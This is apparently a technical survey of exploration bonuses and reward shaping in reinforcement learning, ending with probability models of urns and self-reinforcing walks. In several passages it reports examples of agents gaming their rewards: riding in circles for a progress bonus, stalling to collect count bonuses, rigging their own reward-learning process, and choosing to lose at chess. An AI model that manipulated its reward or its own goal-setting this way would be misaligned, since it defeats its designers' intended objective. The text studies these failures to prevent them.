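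Q-learning makes no explicit forecast and bases its estimates on past rewards. Suppose it averages all past bonuses equally, as with a learning rate of $1/n$. After five visits to the new room, the average is $3.23/5 = 0.65$, while the bonus on the next visit is 0.41. The estimate therefore neither treats the current bonus as permanent nor accounts for its decline.

An agent can also learn about the decline from experience. If the counts reset every episode and the agent learns from whole-episode totals, five visits to the new room yield a total reward of 3.23 each time, and the agent's estimate will approach 3.23 even if it never observes the counts. With lifelong counts, the same five visits yield less in each episode, so past totals are always out of date.

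Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its reward function, while some versions of SARSA may consider them. They base this partly on *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), which studies agents whose chosen actions are sometimes overridden, for example by a supervisor. The paper proves that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without any overriding. SARSA takes the overriding into account if its update uses the next action that was executed, though its equations may then have no solution. If it draws the next action from its own policy instead, it ignores the overriding, as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by their total reward, adapt fully to the overriding.

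These results show that it is too simple to say an algorithm ignores interventions if it learns from other policies' behaviour and adapts if it learns from its own. However, the theorems are about changed actions, and extending them to changed rewards is an analogy, in which a later reward function overrides the choices the agent would have made under the current one.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

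An agent that erases its counts is choosing its own reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines when this is possible for an agent that has to learn its reward function. In the paper, a learning process is a rule that assigns each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$ given a complete history $h$.

The process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

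$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

It is unriggable if the agent cannot shift the result on average. Formally, the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must also hold from any point partway through a history. Otherwise the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

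Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and settles the matter by asking one parent. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's. The same rule can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The same answer, banker or doctor with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
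| Independent answers, each banker or doctor with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable |

When the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact. When their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it cannot rig the result. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, no fact about the world makes one career right, and the career depends on which parent the child asks. In the last row, the child knows the answers in advance, so it picks a career by picking a parent.

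A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might have. Suppose that in the last row, asking the mother costs 1. Asking her then gives 9 under the banker's reward function and 0 under the doctor's, while asking the father gives 10 and 1. The father is the better choice under both. But asking the mother makes the banker's reward function the one that counts, and asking the father makes it the doctor's, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce such a choice after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that unriggable processes never do.

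Unriggable processes can still go wrong if they are influenceable. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing, and it does so because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The swap leaves the average reward function unchanged, since a win for each colour is still equally likely to be rewarded.

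Armstrong and colleagues also ran Q-learning in a small grid world, 1,000 times per setting. In one setting, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but the agent weighted the two careers equally until it asked. It learned to go straight to the banker's money without asking, which was worth 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. A second agent used the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy of going to the mother. It went directly to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. This counterfactual rule makes any learning process uninfluenceable, because nothing the agent does can change what it would have learned under the default policy.

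A fixed utility over histories exists even for a riggable process. One can combine the candidates into a single function,

$$R^\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h),$$

and the agent maximises its expected value. Armstrong and colleagues note that $R^\rho$ does not reveal whether the process was riggable. An agent can therefore plan consistently for a fixed goal while manipulating the process that was supposed to tell it what to want.

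### Novelty and facts

Whether a count bonus is riggable depends on what one calls the reward function. If it is the current set of rewards for the rooms, the process is riggable. After a visit to the left room, the next visit gives a reward of 0.71 on the left or 1 on the right, and after a visit to the right room these values are swapped. If the reward function is the lifetime total $U$, it has probability 1 after every history, so there is nothing to learn and the process is uninfluenceable.

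A novelty bonus is riggable in the first sense by design, because a bonus that did not depend on where the agent had been could not steer it towards somewhere new. The useful questions are whether the agent can change the bonus without exploring, such as by erasing the counts, and whether it foresees that the bonus will decline.

If a reward is meant to track a fact, such as what a user wants, the agent's actions should affect only how much evidence it has about that fact. Uninfluenceability captures this requirement. It is hard to meet in practice, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

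Many systems could combine a learned task reward with a novelty bonus. The bonus then affects which evidence the agent meets first, so even a bonus that is harmless on its own can make a riggable task reward less predictable. If the parents always agree, a child drawn to the nearest unfamiliar room may get its answer earlier or later, but the answer is the same. If they disagree, the parent it happens to visit first determines its career, and a chance difference between random seeds can become a lasting difference in goals.

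### The policy after training

Engineers usually freeze the policy when training stops. The learner maps histories to actions, but a frozen policy that never observed $\phi$ maps only the current state to an action. If the frozen policy is deterministic, some Markov reward makes it the only optimal policy, though the only such reward may be the uninformative one that rewards copying it. No Markov reward does this for a policy that chooses randomly between actions.

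If a policy observed $\phi$ during training, its behavior afterward depends on whether the system keeps updating the counts. If it does, the policy can go on responding to novelty, and a fixed reward over augmented states may describe it well. If it doesn't, the policy behaves as if it were always at the same moment of its training.

In the example of three rooms in a row, an agent has learned to enter whichever neighbouring room it has visited less. If the visit counts for A, B and C are frozen at 2, 3 and 1, the agent goes from B to C, back to B, and then to C again, without ever visiting A. An observer could accurately describe it as an agent that likes C. If the counts were frozen at 1, 3 and 2 instead, the agent would appear to like A, even though its policy was the same. It was trained to spread its visits evenly, not to prefer either room.

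The learner's goal and the frozen policy's can also differ when there is no bonus. In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where eating gives a reward of 21. Going to a nearby bush subtracts 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. If the caterpillar discounts the future steeply enough, its best plan is never to look. It has then learned optimally given its uncertainty, but if the bush does have better food, it ends up with a policy that a more patient, fully informed caterpillar would reject. The mismatch is reversed with MBIE-EB, where the learner plans as if each bonus were permanent, but the policy it settles on is, with high probability, close to optimal for the task.

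## Corrections that keep the task's optimal policies unchanged

MBIE-EB ends up close to the optimal policy because its bonus shrinks until it has little effect. An added reward that stays large can change which policy is best. For example, in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and added a reward for progress towards it. The agent learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the progress reward without reaching the goal.

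Count bonuses can cause a milder version of this problem. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) work out when stalling benefits an agent in DoorKey, a grid world where it must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus for the $n$-th visit to a square within an episode is $\alpha/n$, and turning on the spot counts as another visit. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.025$, an agent next to the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step. Its second, third and fourth visits to the current square give bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063, so it does best to wait three steps before finishing.

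### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the task reward. Over a run of $T$ steps, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

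Arriving in a state adds its potential, and leaving it on the next step subtracts the same amount. If the potential is bounded and the run is endless, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. Every policy's return shifts by this same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best achievable return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the best action does not change.

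Bahrpeyma points out that individual moves around a loop can give positive shaping rewards, but the discounted sum always reduces to the same boundary terms, so the agent gains nothing by looping. This corrects a common overstatement of the result, that going round a loop gives no shaping reward.

In an episode that ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the agent may be able to choose where it ends. Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode restores the guarantee.

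Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, among added rewards that depend only on the transition, no other form is safe in every environment. Other forms can still be safe under extra assumptions, and some of the later methods rely on this.

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a tabular Q-learning agent given shaping rewards from a fixed potential $\Phi$ learns exactly as if it had instead started with $\Phi(s)$ as its estimate for every action in state $s$, provided that it chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state.

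### Why the time indices must match

Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to a potential that changes during training. If $\Phi_k$ is the potential at step $k$, the reward is

$$F_k = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s).$$

The arrival term uses the new potential because the same value is subtracted when the agent next leaves that state. The potential can come from any source, but $\Phi_{k+1}$ must be available when the agent arrives.

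Bahrpeyma explains that shaping with a fixed potential $\Phi$ and a falling weight $w_k$ preserves optimal policies if the shaping reward is $\gamma w_{k+1}\Phi(s') - w_k\Phi(s)$. A natural mistake is to multiply the whole shaping reward by the current weight, giving $w_k[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)]$, which does not preserve them. Suppose an agent walks from A to B to C and then exits. The potentials are 2 at A, 10 at B, 20 at C and 0 at the exit. The discount factor is 0.9, and the weights on the three steps are 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

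| Step | Matched indices | Unmatched indices |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 1 × (0.9 × 10 − 2) = 7.0 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.5 × (0.9 × 20 − 10) = 4.0 |
| C to exit | 0 − 5 = −5.0 | 0.25 × (0 − 20) = −5.0 |
| Discounted total | −2.00 | 6.55 |

With matched indices, the total is minus the starting potential, or −2, as the theorem requires. A different three-step route through rooms with zero potential has the same total. With unmatched indices, that route still totals −2, but the route through B and C totals 6.55. The agent would therefore choose B and C even if the other route's discounted task return were up to 8.55 higher.

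### Paying back the bonus at the end of the episode

Most exploration bonuses are not differences of potentials that a designer chose. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues found a way to convert them, which they call potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). Let $U_t$ be the discounted sum of bonuses from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Any bonus then satisfies

$$F_t = U_t - \gamma U_{t+1},$$

which already has the right form, with potential $-U_t$. The system doesn't need to know $U_t$, because it only ever needs the difference, $F_t$. The trouble comes at the end of the episode. Every bonus has been paid out by then and $U_N = 0$, so the total still depends on what the agent did.

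PBIM therefore gives the bonus as usual until the last step and then deducts everything:

$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & \text{for } t < N-1,\\[2pt] -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n & \text{for } t = N-1.\end{cases}$$

The deduction grows with the delay to make up for discounting, so the corrected bonuses in each episode have a discounted sum of zero. At any point, the discounted sum of the corrected bonuses still to come is therefore the negative of the sum received so far, which the agent's next action cannot change. The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. This holds for count bonuses, curiosity and random network distillation (RND), but not for empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its future actions have a lot of influence.

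Forbes and colleagues explain that a bonus with a total of zero can still help because the agent receives the bonus immediately and the deduction much later. The agent therefore explores before it learns that exploring earns no net bonus. The benefit depends on the agent learning this slowly.

Because most bonuses are positive, the delay also leads the agent to learn at first that the start of an episode is good and the end is bad, even though the goal is often at the end. A normalised version subtracts the running average bonus from each bonus, so the rewards before the last step average about zero.

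Forbes and colleagues trained agents in DoorKey for 10 million steps in three settings, chosen so that the plain bonus would change the best policy rarely, sometimes or often. The table shows the average episode length after training and, in brackets, the number of training steps needed to reach that length. Episodes had a limit of 640 steps.

| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
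|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95 million) | failed | failed |
| Plain count bonus | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 60.5 (2.88 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
| PBIM | 37.1 (2.29 million) | failed | failed |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.8 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |

The normalised version shortened episodes by about 10 steps in the two harder settings, which fits the stalling argument. The version without normalisation failed in those settings, although the same theorem covers it. Forbes and colleagues measured the spread across 16 parallel processes rather than across seeds, so the table gives little indication of how much separate training runs would differ.

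They also tested PBIM in a cliff-walking task with tabular Q-learning and RND, scaling the bonus up so that it would keep distracting the agent. Over 10 runs, agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM did not learn to reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM matched the return of agents with no bonus. In a longer version of the task, 50 squares wide, none of the agents settled on a stable policy, but those with normalised PBIM earned significantly higher returns than those with no bonus.

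### Long episodes and Montezuma's Revenge

A deduction that grows with the delay becomes a serious problem in long episodes. At $\gamma = 0.995$, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 640-step episode leads to a deduction of about 25 at the end. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, episodes can last 4,500 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same bonus leads to a deduction of more than $10^{19}$ at the end of such an episode.

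Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed deductions of this size in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* when they combined PBIM with RND. The agent almost immediately settled on standing still with probability 1 and never scored a point. They ran each version of PBIM only once, but the failure is unsurprising given the arithmetic.

A more general method from the same group, generalised reward matching (GRM), lets the designer choose when to make the deductions:

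$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,m_{t,i}\,F_i.$$

Here $m_{t,i}$ is the share of the bonus from step $i$ that the system deducts at step $t$. For each bonus, the shares must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no deduction may come before its bonus. The simplest version deducts each bonus after $D$ steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. If $D = 0$, the bonus disappears, and if the delay is as long as the episode, GRM becomes PBIM. If $D = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the system deducts 1.01 on the step after a bonus of 1.

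Short delays keep the deductions small but also let the agent learn sooner that the bonus is worth nothing. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues found that shorter delays worked better and used $D = 1$ in the main comparison. Over 10 runs each, both the normalised and unnormalised versions scored significantly lower than uncorrected RND (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031).

Forbes and colleagues also tested policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which Behboudian and colleagues introduced in 2022. PIES reduces the weight of the added reward to zero before training ends. They applied it to the RND bonus and timed the weight to reach zero halfway through training. Performance was good at first, then fell sharply as the weight approached zero. It never recovered in the second half, even though the agent was then training on exactly the reward the designer wanted.

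### Letting the bonus depend on the action

PBIM and GRM require the sum of the remaining corrected bonuses to be the same whatever the agent does next. This is stricter than necessary. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward doubles the agent's total reward without changing the best policy, but GRM would still cancel it.

The method that Forbes and colleagues propose in 2025, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes the bonus only when it would reverse a judgement based on the task reward. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the two rewards. Let $V_E$ and $V_I$ be the values of the current policy under the task reward and the bonus, and let $Q_E$ be the task value of the action. The method compares the current policy's combined value with that of the action:

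$$\Omega = (V_E + V_I) - \left(Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')\right).$$

It then adds a correction to the bonus,

$$F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\ \Omega - \epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E,\\ \max(0,\ \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E,\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

Suppose the current policy is worth 5 in task reward and 2 in bonuses, a total of 7. One action has a task value of only 4, but its bonus of 4 and later bonuses of 1 raise its total to 9. The correction subtracts just over 2, bringing the total slightly below 7. Another action has a task value of 5.5 and only 1 in later bonuses, a total of 6.5. The correction adds 0.5, so its smaller bonuses no longer make it look worse than the current policy. If an action is worse for the task and its total is already below 7, the correction leaves its bonus unchanged.

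ADOPS does not need episodes to end, and it allows the bonus to depend on later actions. Its proof assumes exact values and a learner that settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if its action in one state can be replaced by another that is at least as good while the agent follows the old policy and strictly better while it follows the new one. Forbes and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because a little exploration around the current policy would reveal the improvement. But the two-armed agent that abandons the better arm after four failures settles on an unstable policy.

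Poor value estimates can also make the correction discourage exploration. If the agent underrates an action it has seldom tried, the correction may remove the bonus that would have led it to try that action again. Forbes and colleagues note that value estimates are much better late in training. They therefore tested a variant, ADOPES, that phases the correction in from zero to full strength, along with a version of ADOPES that halves the weight of the bonus.

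In Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 runs per method, all three versions scored higher than uncorrected RND, but the difference was significant only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). Because three versions were compared with the same baseline, this is fairly weak evidence of an improvement. The evidence that ADOPS beats PIES is much stronger, with p-values below 0.0001 for all three versions.

The version with half the bonus weight learned fastest. Forbes and colleagues conclude that PIES did well early on because the usual weight for RND is too high. Some differences between methods may therefore come from the size of the bonus rather than from whether it preserves optimal policies.

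Forbes and colleagues also divided the task rewards by 1,000 instead of clipping each one to between −1 and 1, as standard Atari training does. Clipping makes a reward of 2,000 indistinguishable from one of 1,000 and can itself change the best policy.

### Potentials defined on what the agent knows

PBIM cancels an episode's bonuses when the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues object that what the agent learned in the episode remains useful afterwards, so a potential meant to measure knowledge should carry over. They define the potential on the learner's whole history $h_t$:

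$$F(h_t) = \gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1}).$$

Lidayan and colleagues' first guarantee concerns Bayes-optimal learning algorithms, which are like Kolter and Ng's Bayesian agent except that they maximise expected return over their whole lifetime. If a potential-based reward on histories is added, the algorithm that maximises the shaped return is still Bayes-optimal for the task, by the same cancellation as before. An algorithm that is less than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum under the shaped reward is also less than $\varepsilon$ below it on the task. Conversely, they prove that for any other form of added reward, there is some environment where the best algorithm for the shaped reward is not the best for the task.

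They tested this in meta-learning, where an outer process trains the learning algorithm itself. Each task had two arms that paid out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent had 10 pulls. They tried rewarding the agent for pulling whichever arm had paid out first. Given as a plain bonus, this reward taught the agent to stay with that arm even when it was the worse one. When they used the count of those pulls as a potential instead, the agent learned faster than without shaping and still reached the optimal strategy. These results are averages over 10 seeds.

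A Bayes-optimal learner may still end up with a policy that isn't the best for its actual environment, like the caterpillar that never looks in the bush.

The second guarantee covers ordinary policies, but only if the potential is bounded and never decreases. Over an episode of $N$ steps that starts at training step $t$, shaping adds

$$-\phi(h_t) + \gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N})$$

to the return. The policy affects only the last term. A bounded quantity that never falls must level off, so after some point in training it rises by less than $\varepsilon$ in total. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best task return. The theorem doesn't say when that point comes. It also assumes that all episodes have the same length, so if an episode ends early, the system must add the remaining shaping rewards at the final step.

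The number of distinct states visited meets these conditions in a finite environment, but the lifetime sum of a $1/\sqrt{N}$ bonus does not, because it grows without limit.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate the second guarantee with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 while the rest give nothing. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far. With $\gamma = 0.9$, pulling a new lever always earns 0.9 more in shaping reward than pulling an old one. Once the agent has tried every lever, each pull gives −10 in shaping reward, so shaping no longer favours any lever. Over 32 seeds, the agent with shaping tried more levers than one without it and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. An agent rewarded for the variety of its last 10 pulls kept switching away from the rewarding lever.

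A prediction-error bonus can go up and down, so it doesn't qualify as it stands. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting the curiosity bonus of Pathak and colleagues into two parts. One is an ordinary potential based on a frozen model's errors, and the other is the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of transitions. Television static can't keep raising that accuracy, so the agent has no lasting reason to watch it. The system may replace the frozen model and the set of transitions between episodes but not during one.

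### Over which states the guarantee holds

The cancellation works for any sequence of potentials, but a learner also has to estimate values. Suppose a room's potential falls with each visit. The agent last tried the left door when the potential was 1 and the right door when it was 0.2. Each door's value estimate is lower by the room's potential at the time, so the right door looks better by 0.8 even if the two doors are equally good for the task. An agent that observes the visit count can tell the two situations apart.

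Bahrpeyma sorts changing potentials by what they depend on, which determines the state space for any claim about optimal policies.

| What the potential depends on | Example | Where the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training time only | A weight on a preset timetable | States plus the time |
| A summary that evolves as a Markov chain | Visit counts or beliefs | States plus the summary |
| The learner's internals | Its current value estimates | States plus those internals |
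| The full history, with no adequate summary | A score based on the exact order of all past visits | Whole histories |
| Information from after the transition | A potential refitted on later data, for the arrival term only | Nowhere, because the terms don't match |

Bahrpeyma thinks a guarantee can usually be checked in the original environment only in the first row, and also in the second row if the summary is sufficient. In the third row, a result about the enlarged process doesn't show that the original environment's optimal policies are unchanged.

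### Bonuses in replayed data

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times, so plain bonuses stored there go out of date as visits accumulate.

Old stored rewards can also break the cancellation in potential-based shaping. In the example with rooms A, B and C, suppose the weight on the potential starts at 1 and later drops to 0.5. The agent moves from A to B while the weight is 1, and the system stores a reward that includes $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for arriving at B. The agent moves from B to C after the drop, and that reward includes −5 for leaving B, or −4.5 after discounting. Each reward was correct when the system stored it. But when the learner combines the two transitions to estimate the value of moving from A to B, 4.5 is left over, so it overestimates that value.

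Recomputing only the arrival terms doesn't fix this, because the departure terms still come from the old potential. If the system recomputes both terms with the current potential, they cancel again. Bahrpeyma points out that this is the fixed-potential theorem applied at one moment, and that the learner faces a new shaped problem each time the potential changes. All of these problems have the same optimal policies, but the learner's targets keep changing.

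Bahrpeyma raises the issue about a 2026 method by Müller and Kudenko, which learns a potential from a vision-language model's judgements and periodically rescores the buffer. Müller and Kudenko rely on the theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma argues that their description leaves unclear whether they recompute both terms, and that the theorem does not directly cover the procedure in either case.

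PBIM is also vulnerable. If a system updates the stored bonuses but keeps the old deduction at the end of each episode, the bonuses and the deduction no longer add up to zero.

### An unchanged optimum may still be out of reach

These guarantees concern which policies are optimal, but they don't ensure that a learner will find one. For example, the agent that stood still in Montezuma's Revenge was training on a reward with the same optimal policies as the game.

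Preserving the optimum doesn't guarantee faster learning either. Lidayan and colleagues compared three shaping rewards over 10 seeds in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. With a plain reward for distance from the bottom, the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't help the agent learn, possibly because the agent lost reward whenever the car rolled back. When the potential was a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

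Neural networks can also respond to changes that make no difference in theory. Adding a constant to the potential shifts every policy's return equally. Yet Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that this constant measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning.

The guarantees also don't determine which policy a run ends with when several are optimal. If two routes to the goal are equally short, potential-based shaping leaves them tied, and runs with different seeds may settle on different ones. A designer can avoid correcting the bonus by training one policy to explore and another only on the task reward, but the second policy still has to learn the task from the data the first one gathers.

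## Probability models of processes that feed on their own history

Two runs of the same algorithm can end differently because of tied optima. They can also end differently because early choices affect what data each run gathers later, so even with more data the runs may not reach the same result. Probability theorists have studied this effect since the 1920s in models far simpler than a learning agent. These models contain no rewards, so applying them to reinforcement learning takes an extra step.

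### Two urns

Pólya's urn starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it to the urn along with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

In the simplest version of Friedman's urn, the person adds a ball of the other colour instead. After a red ball, the chance of drawing red again falls to 1/3. After three draws each urn holds five balls, but the probabilities already look quite different:

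| Red balls out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya's urn | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Friedman's urn | 1/24 | 11/24 | 11/24 | 1/24 |

In Pólya's urn, every possible number of red draws remains equally likely however long the process runs, because the order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. Red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and blue, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. As Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, the share of red balls in Pólya's urn settles on a random value in every run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In Friedman's urn, the share tends to one half in every run.

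With unlimited draws, the fraction of blue in a run of Pólya's urn settles at a fixed value, but that value differs between runs. It may be 0.23 in one run and 0.81 in another. The draws in a run have the same probabilities as tosses of a coin whose bias was picked at random beforehand, so an observer can't tell from the draws alone whether the urn had a built-in preference for blue or acquired one through early luck.

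Friedman's urn can also add balls of both colours, for example 1,000 of the drawn colour and one of the other after each draw. The share of each colour still tends to one half, which Pemantle notes many people find counterintuitive. But the share's distance from one half shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/1001}$, where $n$ is the number of draws, so halving that distance takes more than $10^{150}$ times as many draws. In a computer simulation, the limit would therefore appear to be random.

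### Replacing the urn with a differential equation

Let $x$ be the share of red balls and $f(x)$ the chance that the next ball added is red. After $n$ draws from an urn that started with two balls, the next draw changes the share on average by

$$\frac{f(x)-x}{n+3}.$$

The steps shrink roughly like $1/n$, and $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/n$ grows like $\ln n$. With time measured as $t = \ln n$, the share therefore roughly follows

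$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) - x.$$

A resting point is a value of $x$ where the right-hand side is zero. It is stable if nearby shares move towards it and unstable if they move away. The noise in the draws keeps the share from settling at an unstable point between 0 and 1, but the share has some chance of settling at each stable point that the process can approach.

Several limits can arise in a third urn model. Someone draws three balls, replacing each before drawing the next, and then adds one ball of the majority colour.

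| Urn | $f(x)$ | Resting points | Limit of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman's (other colour only) | $1-x$ | 1/2, stable | 1/2 |
| Pólya's | $x$ | Every value | Random, anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Majority of three | $3x^2-2x^3$ | 0 and 1, stable; 1/2, unstable | 0 or 1 |

If the majority urn starts with one ball of each colour, half of all runs end almost entirely red and half almost entirely blue. Time in the equation is logarithmic, so as much of it passes between draws 10 and 100 as between draws 1 million and 10 million. A chance imbalance in the first few draws therefore takes many draws to undo later.

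### Walks that depend on past visits

An agent moves between states, so its choices depend on its current state as well as its history. Pemantle's *Vertex-Reinforced Random Walk* studies a walker that goes from room $i$ to room $j$ with probability proportional to $R_{ij}S_j$. The weight $R_{ij}$ is fixed and the same in both directions, and $S_j$ is one plus the number of visits to room $j$.

Let $V$ be the visit record, the share of past visits that went to each room. Over a stretch of $L$ steps that is long in itself but short compared with the $n$ steps so far, the record barely changes. The walker therefore behaves like an ordinary Markov chain with fixed probabilities and visits the rooms in that chain's long-run proportions, $\pi(V)$. This gives

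$$V(n+L) \approx V(n) + \frac{L}{n}\left[\pi(V(n)) - V(n)\right],$$

and, again in logarithmic time, $dV/dt = \pi(V) - V$. At a resting point, the record leads the walker to visit rooms in the same proportions as before.

Along any path of this equation, $H(V) = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}V_iV_j$ never decreases. Pemantle proves that, under conditions on the weights, the record converges with probability 1. It has a positive probability of converging to each isolated peak of $H$ and zero probability of converging to a point that is clearly not a peak.

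In one of the paper's examples with three rooms, staying in room 1 has weight 3, staying in room 2 or 3 has weight 2, and moving between rooms 2 and 3 has weight 4. All other moves have weight 1. The walker starts in room 1 and stays there on the first step with probability 3/5. If it stays, the probability of staying again rises to 3/4. If it moves to room 2 instead, it goes straight back with probability 1/9. In the long run, the walker either spends nearly all its time in room 1 or divides it equally between rooms 2 and 3, and both outcomes have positive probability.

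A walker attracted to familiar rooms can still reach the same outcome in every run. If it has to change rooms at every step and all such moves have equal weight, its visits even out, because it can't stay in a favourite room and keeps adding to the counts of the others.

On an endless row of rooms, by contrast, the walker eventually stays within five neighbouring rooms. Which five is random, and settling there can take a very long time. Pemantle discusses simulations of slime-producing bacteria in which a weakly reinforced walker appeared to wander indefinitely, and argues that this walker must also become trapped, but too slowly for the simulations to show.

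### One resting point or several

These walks belong to a larger class, self-interacting Markov chains. *Large Deviations for Empirical Measures of Self-Interacting Markov Chains* (Budhiraja, Waterbury and Zoubouloglou, 2023) defines them using a function $G$ that turns the visit record $m$ into a table of transition probabilities $G(m)$ for the next step. A resting point is a record $\pi^*$ with $\pi^*G(\pi^*) = \pi^*$. If $G$ is continuous, at least one resting point exists, but there may be more.

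Benaïm and Raimond (2008), in *A class of non homogeneous self interacting random processes*, extend the differential-equation method to chains whose probabilities also depend on hidden variables. They assume that the number of states is finite and, roughly, that the probabilities change more and more slowly and the chain doesn't split into parts the walker can never leave. Even then, the record may not settle, because the equation can have cycles.

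Benaïm and Raimond, in *Self Interacting Diffusions III*, study a particle that moves randomly on a closed surface while its past positions repel or attract it. If position $x$ affects position $y$ in the same way that $y$ affects $x$, the record of past positions cannot cycle, and it moves towards states where a quantity called the free energy has zero slope. When the past repels the particle, the free energy has a single minimum, so every run has the same limit. When the past attracts it, there may be several minima, and each stable minimum has a positive probability of being the limit.

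A particle weakly attracted to its own past positions can still have only one possible long-run distribution. On an ordinary sphere, if the pull is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the current and past positions, the particle covers the surface evenly as long as the strength of the pull is no more than 3, because random motion spreads the particle out faster than the pull gathers it.

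Repulsion also speeds up convergence, as Benaïm and Raimond (2009) show in *Self-interacting diffusions IV*. Doshi, Hu and Eun (2023), in *Self-Repellent Random Walks on General Graphs*, put this to practical use. They take an ordinary reversible random walk that visits each state $j$ in a target proportion $\mu_j$ and multiply the chance of moving to $j$ by

$$\left(\frac{x_j}{\mu_j}\right)^{-\alpha},$$

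where $x_j$ is the state's share of visits so far. They prove that the record converges to the target for every $\alpha \ge 0$ and that the variance of the resulting estimates falls at least as fast as $1/\alpha$. With a large enough $\alpha$, the walk even gives more precise estimates than independent random samples. Slightly negative values, which attract the walker to familiar states, still lead to the target. In simulations with stronger attraction, the walk failed to converge to it.

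### From visit records to rewards

A novelty bonus pushes an agent away from its past behaviour, and a reward for familiar states pulls it back. The urn models describe the result exactly in a simple case, the earlier example of two rooms off a hall, with one visit to each already recorded. If $q$ is a room's share of the visits so far, the novelty reward is $-\ln q$ and the familiarity reward is $\ln q$.

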